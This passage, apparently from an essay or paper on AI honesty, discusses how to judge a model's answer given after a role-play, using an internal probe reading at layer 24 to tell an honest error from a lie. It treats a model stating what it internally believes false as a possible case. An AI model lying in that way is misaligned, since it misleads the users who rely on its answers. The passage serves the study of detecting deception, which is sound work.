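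After the role-play, the verdict depends first on whether the user is still playing. If so, the answer is part of the story and honesty is not at issue. If the user wants a factual answer, the low reading at layer 24 suggests that the model made an error, although the answer would count as dishonest under the reflective standard. If the reading had stayed at 0.92 and that encoding had met the criteria for belief, the same answer would be a lie. In either case, the role-play is still in the conversation, so the model can reasonably be expected to say that its answer comes from the story.
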